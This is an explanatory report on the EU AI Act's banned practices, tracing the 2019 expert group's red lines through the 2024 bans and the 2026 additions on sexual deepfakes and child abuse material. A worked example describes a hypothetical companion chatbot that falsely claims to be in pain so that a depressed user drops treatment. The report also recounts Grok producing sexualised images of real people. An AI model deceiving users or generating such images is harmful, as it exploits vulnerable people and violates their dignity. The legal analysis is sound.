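# The EU AI Act's banned practices as legally binding red lines for AI uses

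## The 2019 expert group's red lines and what became of them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to the harm it could do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually presents it as a pyramid of four risk tiers. The top tier holds the prohibited practices, which Article 5 lists and which no certification procedure for high-risk systems can make lawful. The next tier holds high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Companies may sell these only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The third tier carries disclosure duties, such as a chatbot maker's duty to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, from spam filters to most video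 games, counts as minimal risk and brings few or no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' systems.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a company builds a face-matching system and a police force uses it, the company is the provider and the police force is the deployer.

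A red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour considered too dangerous or wrong to permit. Use red lines limit what people and organisations may do with an AI system, while behaviour red lines limit what the system itself may do, whatever its user asks, and its designers must ensure that it complies. Campaigners for an international agreement on AI have emphasised this distinction in recent years. The debate in Brussels began earlier, in 2018, and was mostly about uses.

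### The drafting of the guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it to write non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining the red lines. They held workshops and drew up a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The article gives four examples: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI that hides the fact that it is AI. Metzinger also named AI "that people can no longer understand and control" in an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, quoted in the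 mailing-list post *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*. Of the candidates on record, this comes closest to a behaviour red line.

The group had 52 members. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26 from industry, half the group, when they included lobbying associations. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, thought it "too industry-dominated" and pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection.

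According to Metzinger, the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, first asked him "in a gentle voice" whether the group could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the term "red lines" too, although Metzinger had a mandate to write red lines. Pachl gave Klöver and Fanta a compatible account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Both accounts come from the losing side of the dispute, and there is no public account from the other side.

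### What changed between the draft and the final text

The group published a draft for consultation on 18 December 2018 and the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. Neither version contained the red lines. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) does not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable", so the dispute over those words had ended before the draft became public.

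The draft does include a section headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", which covers all four of the candidates in Klöver and Fanta's article but qualifies each to some degree. Automatic identification raises "strong concerns" where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly warrants it. Mass scoring of citizens is a concern when it happens without consent and "in deviation of fundamental rights", while scoring in a single domain, such as schools or driving licences, calls for transparency and ideally an opt-out. The draft is firmer on covert AI, stating that a person "always has to know" whether the other party is a human or a machine. The passage on lethal autonomous weapons supports a European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position, but also notes that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. According to a preface to the section,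 the members had not agreed on whether, or how far, these areas were a concern, and they sought the public's views.

Metzinger wrote in his op-ed that three red lines were "completely deleted" and the rest watered down. The four best-known candidates all remained in the draft as concerns, so the three deleted ones must have been other items, from working lists that the group never published. His count is therefore hard to check, but the watering down is clear enough from the text.

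The final guidelines of April 2019 kept the concerns but moved them to a last section, after the practical checklist and a set of examples of the good that AI can do. In the draft, they had come at the end of the first chapter, on fundamental rights and ethical purpose, and the chapter's key guidance included a call to "remain vigilant" about them. The final text also added a discussion of trade-offs, covering how to weigh conflicting principles and document the result. Metzinger objected to this, telling Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles and that one cannot negotiate everything, least of all fundamental rights.

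The passage on long-term risks fared worst. The draft had named three: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them) and an artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. It called their probability perhaps "very low" and the potential harm in some instances "very high", and argued that this justified spending money to reduce the uncertainty. It explained each risk in a footnote, and in the one on self-improving AI it warned that such a system might lose alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

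According to Klöver and Fanta, this section disappeared completely after two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The article includes no response from either. It reports that all that remained was a footnote recording that some members saw "strong AI", artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks and that "many others" thought this unrealistic. "Completely" is a little strong, because the published guidelines keep a short general paragraph on longer-term concerns, to which the footnote is attached. But the main text no longer names the scenarios, and the explanations of them are gone.

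### The case for the final wording, and "ethics washing"

The fullest defence comes from Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission and later wrote about it in her own name. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the rules of procedure called for consensus so that no one camp could impose its views. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did. She adds that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her main example is artificial general intelligence, which they argued over until the last hour of the last meeting.

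On the long-term risks, this fits what Klöver and Fanta heard, since the two people said to have threatened to walk out were academics, not lobbyists. It is a weaker answer on the red lines, which Smuha does not discuss by name. Consensus stops a bloc from forcing words into a text but makes it easy to keep words out, and a group with half the seats hardly needs a majority to get a phrase deleted. The absence of dissents does not prove much either. Metzinger signed too, and in his op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the result a compromise "of which I am not proud" and also the best text on the subject in the world.

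Smuha has a better argument from the guidelines' wording. The section on trade-offs states that certain fundamental rights and the principles tied to them "are absolute", giving human dignity as the example, and that nobody may balance them against other interests. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is a kind of prohibition, but it doesn't list the banned uses. Under a red line in Metzinger's sense, a company would have known in advance that it could not build, say, a citizen-scoring system, whereas the April text leaves it to work out for itself whether its system violates human dignity. The summary of Floridi's *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* defends the guidelines as offering "a clear benchmark" for judging how responsibly people develop AI.

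Metzinger's larger charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws that would disrupt their business models. He thought governments sometimes did it too. Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that an expert group has no power to make law, and that nobody had declared a pause on legislation. The same group was due to advise on binding rules in its second document.

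If the charge was that ethics would replace law, it proved wrong in the EU, which had a binding statute five years later. The work on ethics may still have delayed that law by some months. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, and that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Nothing public shows that anyone intended a delay.

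### From recommendation to law, 2019 to 2024

Less than three months after publishing its April 2019 guidelines without red lines, the same group of 52 people recommended one outright ban and asked others to define the remaining red lines. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, sat in the group, had responded to the guidelines by urging the Commission to lay down Europe's red lines. The group's second document, published on 26 June 2019, made more than a hundred recommendations. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders sat in the group, lists the most striking ones, starting with a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. The list also includes calls to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders, refrain from unjustified biometric tracking and identification,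 and restrict the development of automated lethal weapons. Access Now welcomed the ban on scoring and the call for criteria for red lines, but complained that the document aimed above all to get as much AI into use as fast as possible.

Ursula von der Leyen, then about to take over as Commission president, had promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper for consultation. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI in selected sectors and no bans. A version leaked in January had raised the idea of a three-to-five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public places, but the published text instead proposed a "broad European debate". The White Paper also left out military AI. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh,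 another philosopher in the group, protested that the Commission had written the paper without any direct input from the group and that members had learned of its publication from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with four bans in Article 5. Two concerned manipulation, one through subliminal techniques and the other through exploiting people's age or disability. The third prohibited social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, which was narrower than the ban on mass-scale scoring that the expert group had wanted. The fourth prohibited law enforcement, with exceptions, from using real-time remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance as a camera records them) in publicly accessible spaces. The proposal required disclosure of covert AI instead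 of banning it, and excluded systems made exclusively for military purposes.

The list mostly grew from there. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces and a ban on all social scoring. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the scoring ban to private companies. The European Parliament went furthest in its position of 14 June 2023, which removed the police exceptions for live facial recognition and prohibited most identification from recorded footage. It also added bans on predictive policing, on sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data, on untargeted scraping of facial images, and on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools.

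The final negotiations, which ended in December 2023, reversed some of these changes. Police regained their exceptions for live identification, and identification from recordings became a high-risk use, which the law permits under conditions. The ban on emotion recognition now covers only workplaces and education, and the ban on predictive policing covers only assessments of a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. The scraping ban and the extension of the scoring ban to private bodies survived. The 2024 Act prohibits eight practices, twice as many as the Commission had proposed, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

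The expert group's work preceded the bans, but the record does not show that it caused them. The best evidence for a causal link is citizen scoring, where an explicit recommendation in 2019 was followed by an explicit ban in the 2021 proposal. However, the Commission's 2020 White Paper contained no such ban, and two members of the group say the Commission wrote it without consulting them. The Commission did credit the group in the explanatory text of the 2021 proposal, but for the requirements for high-risk systems, which it derived from the group's ethics guidelines. Parliament added four of the eight bans, on crime prediction, scraping, emotion recognition and biometric sorting, after years of pressure from data protection authorities and civil society groups.

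The table follows each candidate from the draft to the Act. The last row is the item from Metzinger's op-ed.

| Candidate red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | A concern, with support for Parliament's resolution | No rules for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act's scope |
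| Citizen scoring | A concern when done without consent and against fundamental rights | Article 5 prohibits social scoring by public and private bodies where it leads to unjustified or out-of-context ill-treatment | Banned, subject to that test |
| Automated identification by face | A concern without consent or a clear legal warrant | Article 5 prohibits live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions, and the scraping of faces to build databases | Partly banned |
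| AI that hides that it is AI | People must know, or be able to find out, that they face a machine | Article 50 requires providers to inform people, unless it is obvious | Disclosure duty only |
| AI that people cannot understand or control | Self-improving AI among the long-term concerns | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Not banned |

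## The eight bans enacted in 2024: manipulation, social scoring, biometrics and the rest

Article 5(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the eight original bans in points (a) to (h). Most of them ban a type of AI system only if it meets a certain condition, so even an objectionable system is not banned under that point if it doesn't meet the condition. Some exceptions are in the article itself, while others appear only in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but are not rules themselves.

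| Point | What the Act bans | Condition | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | They distort a person's behaviour, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Lawful medical treatment and ordinary lawful advertising (recital 29) |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | It distorts behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | As for (a) |
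| (c) | Social scoring over a period of time | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose (recital 31) |
| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
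| (e) | Building or expanding facial recognition databases | The images come from untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions | At work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by their biometric data | The aim is to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, including in law enforcement |
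| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification | For law enforcement, in publicly accessible spaces | Three purposes, with authorisation |

### Selling, supplying and using

Seven of the eight bans prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own system for its intended purpose. A provider can therefore break the law before the system has harmed anyone, and an employer can break it by using a tool somebody else built to infer workers' emotions.

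Point (h) bans only the use of a system, so a company may sell live facial recognition to a police force, and only the police can break the ban. In the legal commentary *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, García Majado finds no clear reason for this leniency. A likely reason is that police may use these systems for certain purposes, which they could not do if nobody could supply them.

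The ban applies to "publicly accessible" spaces, which include shops, stadiums, stations and ticketed events, but not prisons, border control areas or online spaces. It also covers only law enforcement, so a shop that matches customers' faces against a watchlist on its own behalf does not breach Article 5. The shop may still breach data protection law. García Majado cites the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona, which Spain's data protection agency penalised under the EU's general data protection rules for using facial recognition to keep out people whom courts had barred from its stores.

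On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. The text was still a draft awaiting translation. Versions in all official languages have existed since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so companies worked from a draft for almost six months.

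### Manipulation, applied to a chatbot

Suppose a companion app for lonely people has a chatbot that claims to be in pain whenever a user tries to end a conversation. Over some months, it persuades a user with depression to stop a course of treatment and rely on the app instead. Point (a) applies only if four elements are all present.

The first is the technique, which must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique uses sounds or images that people cannot perceive. The legislators added the other two kinds because people can notice a trick and still be unable to resist it. A chatbot's false claim to be suffering seems deceptive enough to meet this condition.

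The technique must also materially distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" the person's ability to make an informed decision. Ordinary persuasion does not meet this threshold, and recital 29 excludes common, lawful advertising practices. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect of the technique, so a regulator need not prove that the company intended it.

The causal link is probably the hardest element to prove. The system must lead the user to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. People with depression also abandon treatment without a chatbot's influence, and a company's lawyers would point this out.

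Finally, the practice must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the user or someone else. Recital 29 mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, including harm that builds up over time, so a serious relapse would qualify.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include a similar case, a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise habits. The Commission considers that the ban applies if some users will foreseeably follow advice they would otherwise have ignored and come to serious harm, even if the provider did not intend this. More generally, it thinks the ban may cover the most harmful companion and self-help chatbots, which leaves most of them lawful. An app that flatters its users and keeps them up too late may well manipulate them, but lost sleep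 and the cost of a monthly subscription are unlikely to count as significant harm.

Point (b) may protect the user in the example better. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm but omits the requirement that the person take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The regulator therefore has one less thing to prove if the depression is a long-term condition that amounts to a disability and the app exploits it. The same applies if an app exploits children's inexperience.

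### Social scoring, applied to welfare fraud

Point (c) covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It bans this scoring only if the score leads to detrimental treatment that fails either of two tests.

Suppose a welfare agency scores housing allowance recipients on their risk of fraud. The system compares the income and household size they declare with tax and payroll records, and it sends the cases with the highest scores to an investigator. The agency passes both tests because the data are relevant to the allowance and a check on the facts is a mild consequence.

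Now the agency adds people's social media posts and their performance at work. This fails the first test, on unrelated contexts, because a claimant loses the allowance for behaviour that has nothing to do with housing. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of an agency that estimates fraud from data such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms.

The second test is whether the treatment is too harsh for the behaviour. If the agency went back to its original data but stopped all payments for a year to anyone whose score rose after two late forms, the data would come from the right context, but the penalty would be disproportionate. García Majado applies the same test to employers, who may score a worker on data from that job as long as the consequences are not disproportionate.

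A fraud-scoring system that passes both tests is generally still subject to the Act's duties for high-risk systems if public authorities use it to decide on benefits. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those duties for this type of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the ban accounts for more of the Act's control over these systems than the legislators had planned.

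### Live facial recognition and its permitted purposes

The article gives the police three purposes for which they may use live identification in public, provided that it is strictly necessary:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
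- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex to the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

If a child disappears, for instance, police might want to compare every face that passes a railway station's cameras with the child's photograph. They may do this only if their country has passed a law permitting it. The Act does not require member states to pass such a law, and in those without one the ban has no exceptions. Where the law exists, the police must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, register it in an EU database, and then get authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authorisation must limit the search in time and place, and the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

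In an emergency, police may start using real-time remote biometric identification without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also report each use to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises products under the Act). No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

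The police could not run the same search for a known pickpocket, because pickpocketing is not on the list of crimes. They could still search recorded footage afterwards, which the Act treats as high-risk. Under Recital 17, adding a short delay does not turn live identification into a search of recordings.

### Do the conditions and exclusions hollow out the bans?

García Majado thinks Article 5 is "less restrictive than it might seem at first glance", partly because a regulator must prove every one of a ban's many conditions for it to apply. García Majado's main example is the ban on crime prediction. It applies to individuals, so software that forecasts which streets will see burglaries is lawful. It concerns future crimes, not the investigation of past ones, and it does not cover administrative offences. It also applies only where the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or personality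 traits, so a police force can avoid the ban by adding another kind of evidence.

Some of the exceptions are also vague. Police may use a prediction to support a human assessment, but the Act doesn't specify how much the human must do, and people tend to defer to a computer's answer. The exception for reading employees' emotions for "safety reasons" could also be interpreted broadly. García Majado sees the rule on live facial recognition as less a prohibition than a detailed regulation of how police may use it. That is a fair description of the text, which is mostly about procedure, but it slightly understates the effect, because police still may not scan crowds for anyone on a general watchlist.

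The legislators defend the conditions as part of a "proportionate" approach that fits the rule to the risk. They argue in recital 33 that a substantial public interest can outweigh the danger of facial recognition in a few narrowly defined situations. On social scoring and advertising, they wanted to leave lawful everyday practices alone. These are reasonable grounds for having conditions, but they do not explain every choice. In recital 44, the legislators justify banning emotion recognition at work and in schools by its weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power in those settings. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to asylum interviews and police interrogations, but the ban does not cover these, and no recital explains why.

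The complaint about thresholds also fits some bans much better than others. The manipulation ban has so many conditions that it is hard to imagine a case succeeding without the provider's internal documents. The ban on scraping faces has one condition and no exceptions, so a regulator could prove a breach by showing how the database was built.

A larger gap lies outside Article 5, because the Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. An intelligence service using such a system may therefore do any of the eight things in the table without breaching the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded military systems, and the Council added defence and national security. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public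 international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activity.

The treaty argument is strong, but the line between national security and ordinary policing is vague. García Majado fears that governments will use national security as a pretext, for example to run banned systems at borders. But the Act still covers police use of a system that the army also uses. The Court of Justice has also held that a government cannot set aside EU law merely by citing national security, so data protection law may still apply, especially where a private company collects the data.

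Further gaps have received less attention. Because of old treaty opt-outs, Denmark is not bound by the rules on police use of live facial recognition, crime prediction and biometric sorting, and Ireland is exempt in some areas of police cooperation. European companies may also sell a banned system abroad if nobody uses its output in the EU. Parliament tried and failed to prohibit such exports. García Majado mentions two sales to China before the Act: facial recognition from the French firm Idemia for the Shanghai police, and facial expression analysis software from the Dutch firm Noldus for the ministry of public security.

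Some of the bans repeat older law. The EU's data protection rules already prohibited most processing of biometric data to reveal someone's religion or sexual orientation. In such cases, the Act adds a ban on selling the system and a much larger fine.

### Fines and authorities

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, "whichever is higher" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a firm with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum of €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with €10 million in turnover faces a maximum of €700,000. Most other breaches of the Act carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for the large firm.

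Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The ban on live facial recognition applies only to those acting for law enforcement, so in some countries the people it covers may never face the Act's largest fines.

National market surveillance authorities used to be responsible for almost all AI systems. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole responsibility for two groups. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. Exceptions to this group include systems that police and border authorities provide and certain systems in banking, critical infrastructure and the courts. The second group is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as the EU's Digital Services Act defines them.

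The AI Office would therefore supervise the companion app in the earlier example if the app's maker had also developed the underlying model. A national authority would supervise it if the maker used someone else's model. National authorities also supervise deployers, such as the welfare agency and the railway police, unless the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider. A national authority that suspects a company on the AI Office's list can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

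The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and order a company to keep its data. Before ruling against a company, the Office must send it the preliminary findings, and it must publish its decision. It may accept binding commitments from the company instead of ruling. To force compliance, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for the firm with €10 billion in annual turnover.

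### When enforcement began

Article 113 brings the Act into application in stages, so published accounts give three different dates for the start of enforcement, each right for a different part of the law. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The chapters on penalties and governance followed on 2 August 2025, and from then on national authorities could in principle impose fines for prohibited practices. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains most of the investigative powers and the right to lodge a complaint, has applied only since 2 August 2026.

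The AI Office's new powers over AI systems date from the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. So do the Commission's powers to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover, the start of which Stan (2026) describes as the end of the grace period in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These fining powers concern the separate chapter on models, not Article 5.

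The bans thus had legal force for six months before anyone could fine a company for breaking them. Supervisors got their full powers a year after that. The legislators staggered the dates on purpose, explaining in recital 179 that even before fines were possible, the bans would affect other proceedings, such as civil cases where a claimant could argue that a system was illegal.

No investigation, court case or fine under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported on a first test of the Act, which concerned incidents at AI laboratories. Companies may have dropped the banned practices in time, or few may ever have engaged in them. Supervisors may also not have been ready. In the 2026 amendments, the legislators acknowledged delays in setting up the national authorities, and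 the chapter that gives those authorities most of their powers had applied for only four months by December.

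## The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Article 5 grew from eight bans to ten in July 2026, when no authority had yet publicly enforced any of the original eight. The new bans cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Adding them took a new law because only Parliament and the Council can change Article 5, although the Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses on its own authority. The Commission's role is to review the bans and the high-risk list every year, report its findings to Parliament and the Council, and consider proposing legislation if it sees a need.

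### The Commission's first review

The first of these reviews, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026. The Act sets criteria for extending the high-risk list but none for extending the bans in Article 5, so the Commission inferred two from the bans' purpose. A candidate must be a new or emerging practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and that no existing ban covers. It must also fall into a gap left by other EU legislation.

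At a meeting in May 2025, most member states saw no need for change, and nine confirmed this in writing. They pointed out that the bans had applied for only a few months and that nobody was enforcing them yet, so there was little experience to go on.

A member state that the Commission does not name suggested banning AI built to write or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure, break into databases or put fundamental rights at risk. The Commission answered that existing EU law seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, citing cybersecurity legislation and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. The proposal therefore failed the second criterion, though the Commission marked the issue for further monitoring.

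A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents asked for additional bans. This is weak evidence of broad satisfaction with the list, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, and the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems. Some respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules protected people too little. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, so such evidence could hardly have existed yet.

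The Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They covered 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025.

| Group | Share of incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military AI |
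| AI in products under EU safety law | About 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Covered by disclosure duties, or purely hypothetical | No figure | Deepfakes without a watermark |
| Possibly relevant to Article 5 | About 20% | Live biometric identification, emotion recognition at work, sexual deepfakes, scams |
| In the Act's high-risk areas | About 10% | Software that scans CVs or flags housing benefit claims for fraud |

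These shares are rough. The database gathers its entries with the help of AI, mostly from press coverage, and publishes only short summaries. The Commission acknowledged that the entries were neither complete nor fully verified, that many incidents happened outside Europe and that some descriptions lacked enough detail to classify. It gave no exact proportions within the groups, so the number of sexual deepfake cases among the roughly 750 incidents in the Article 5 group is unknown.

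The review's main finding concerned systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. The Commission concluded that points (a) and (b), the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability, could not cover these systems because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It called this a "potential regulatory gap". However, it did not work through the second criterion as it had for malware, although EU directives on child sexual abuse and on violence against women already deal with some of the same conduct.

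Parliament and the Council had agreed on the new bans 13 days before the yearly review came out, so the review cannot have triggered them.

### How the bans passed, and Grok's part in it

The Digital Omnibus on AI introduced the bans. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties, and the proposal contained no new prohibitions. The Council added the bans when it agreed its position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) mentions a last-minute exception that would let police generate synthetic child abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks.

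On 26 March the European Parliament adopted its own position, including a ban on "nudifier" systems, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. Its version of the ban was similar to the Council's. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, both were meant to exempt systems with adequate safeguards, but only the Council's mentioned child abuse material. The 7 May deal covered both sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

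Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, this time with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package, so the abstentions are weak evidence of doubts about the bans. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the package through Parliament, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply.

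Many accounts link the bans to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that is built into the social network X. At the start of 2026, its users generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* places the ban "in the wake of the scandal involving Grok". Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that nudification apps had spread and caused scandals for years, and that members of Parliament started the push for a ban before Grok brought probably the largest wave of public attention.

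The dates suggest that Grok played a large role, since the bans were missing in November and by March both institutions wanted them. But respondents to the Commission's consultation had already raised nude deepfakes by July 2025, and the incidents in its review all predate the scandal. Grok probably made a known problem urgent just as a bill amending the AI Act was open for changes. Without that bill, a ban would have had to wait for a separate proposal from the Commission. Michael McNamara, who steered the package alongside Kokalari, told RTÉ in March that Parliament had drawn a red line.

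### What the two bans cover

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation. Posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-altered version of it.

Recital 12 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains the terms. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the setting, so the ban covers a believable nude on the moon but not a cartoon. The ban does not cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it seems not to cover an app that puts a stranger into a bikini without consent, however humiliating the result. Clothes try-on apps and medical simulations are also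 lawful, provided that they either expose nothing intimate or have the person's consent. Under a new paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate picture counts only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the picture or adding a caption does not count.

Point (bb) uses the definition of child sexual abuse material in a 2011 directive. The ban covers wholly synthetic material and has no exception for consent. It does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person was legally entitled to do what they did. Recital 13 gives as examples police investigating crimes and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban. Without the testing example, a company might break the law by testing its own safeguards.

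### Who breaks them

Like most of Article 5, the two points prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A new paragraph 1a narrows these bans considerably by setting separate conditions for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to produce the material intentionally.

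The ban clearly covers a dedicated nudification app of the kind Köver describes as typical. A user signs up with an email address, uploads an ordinary portrait and gets back a realistic nude, without the consent of the person shown. Making such images is the app's intended purpose, so blocking a few forbidden words would not make it lawful. A service for consenting adults could still be lawful, but under recital 12 it would need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Asking the user to tick a box confirming someone else's consent is unlikely to be enough.

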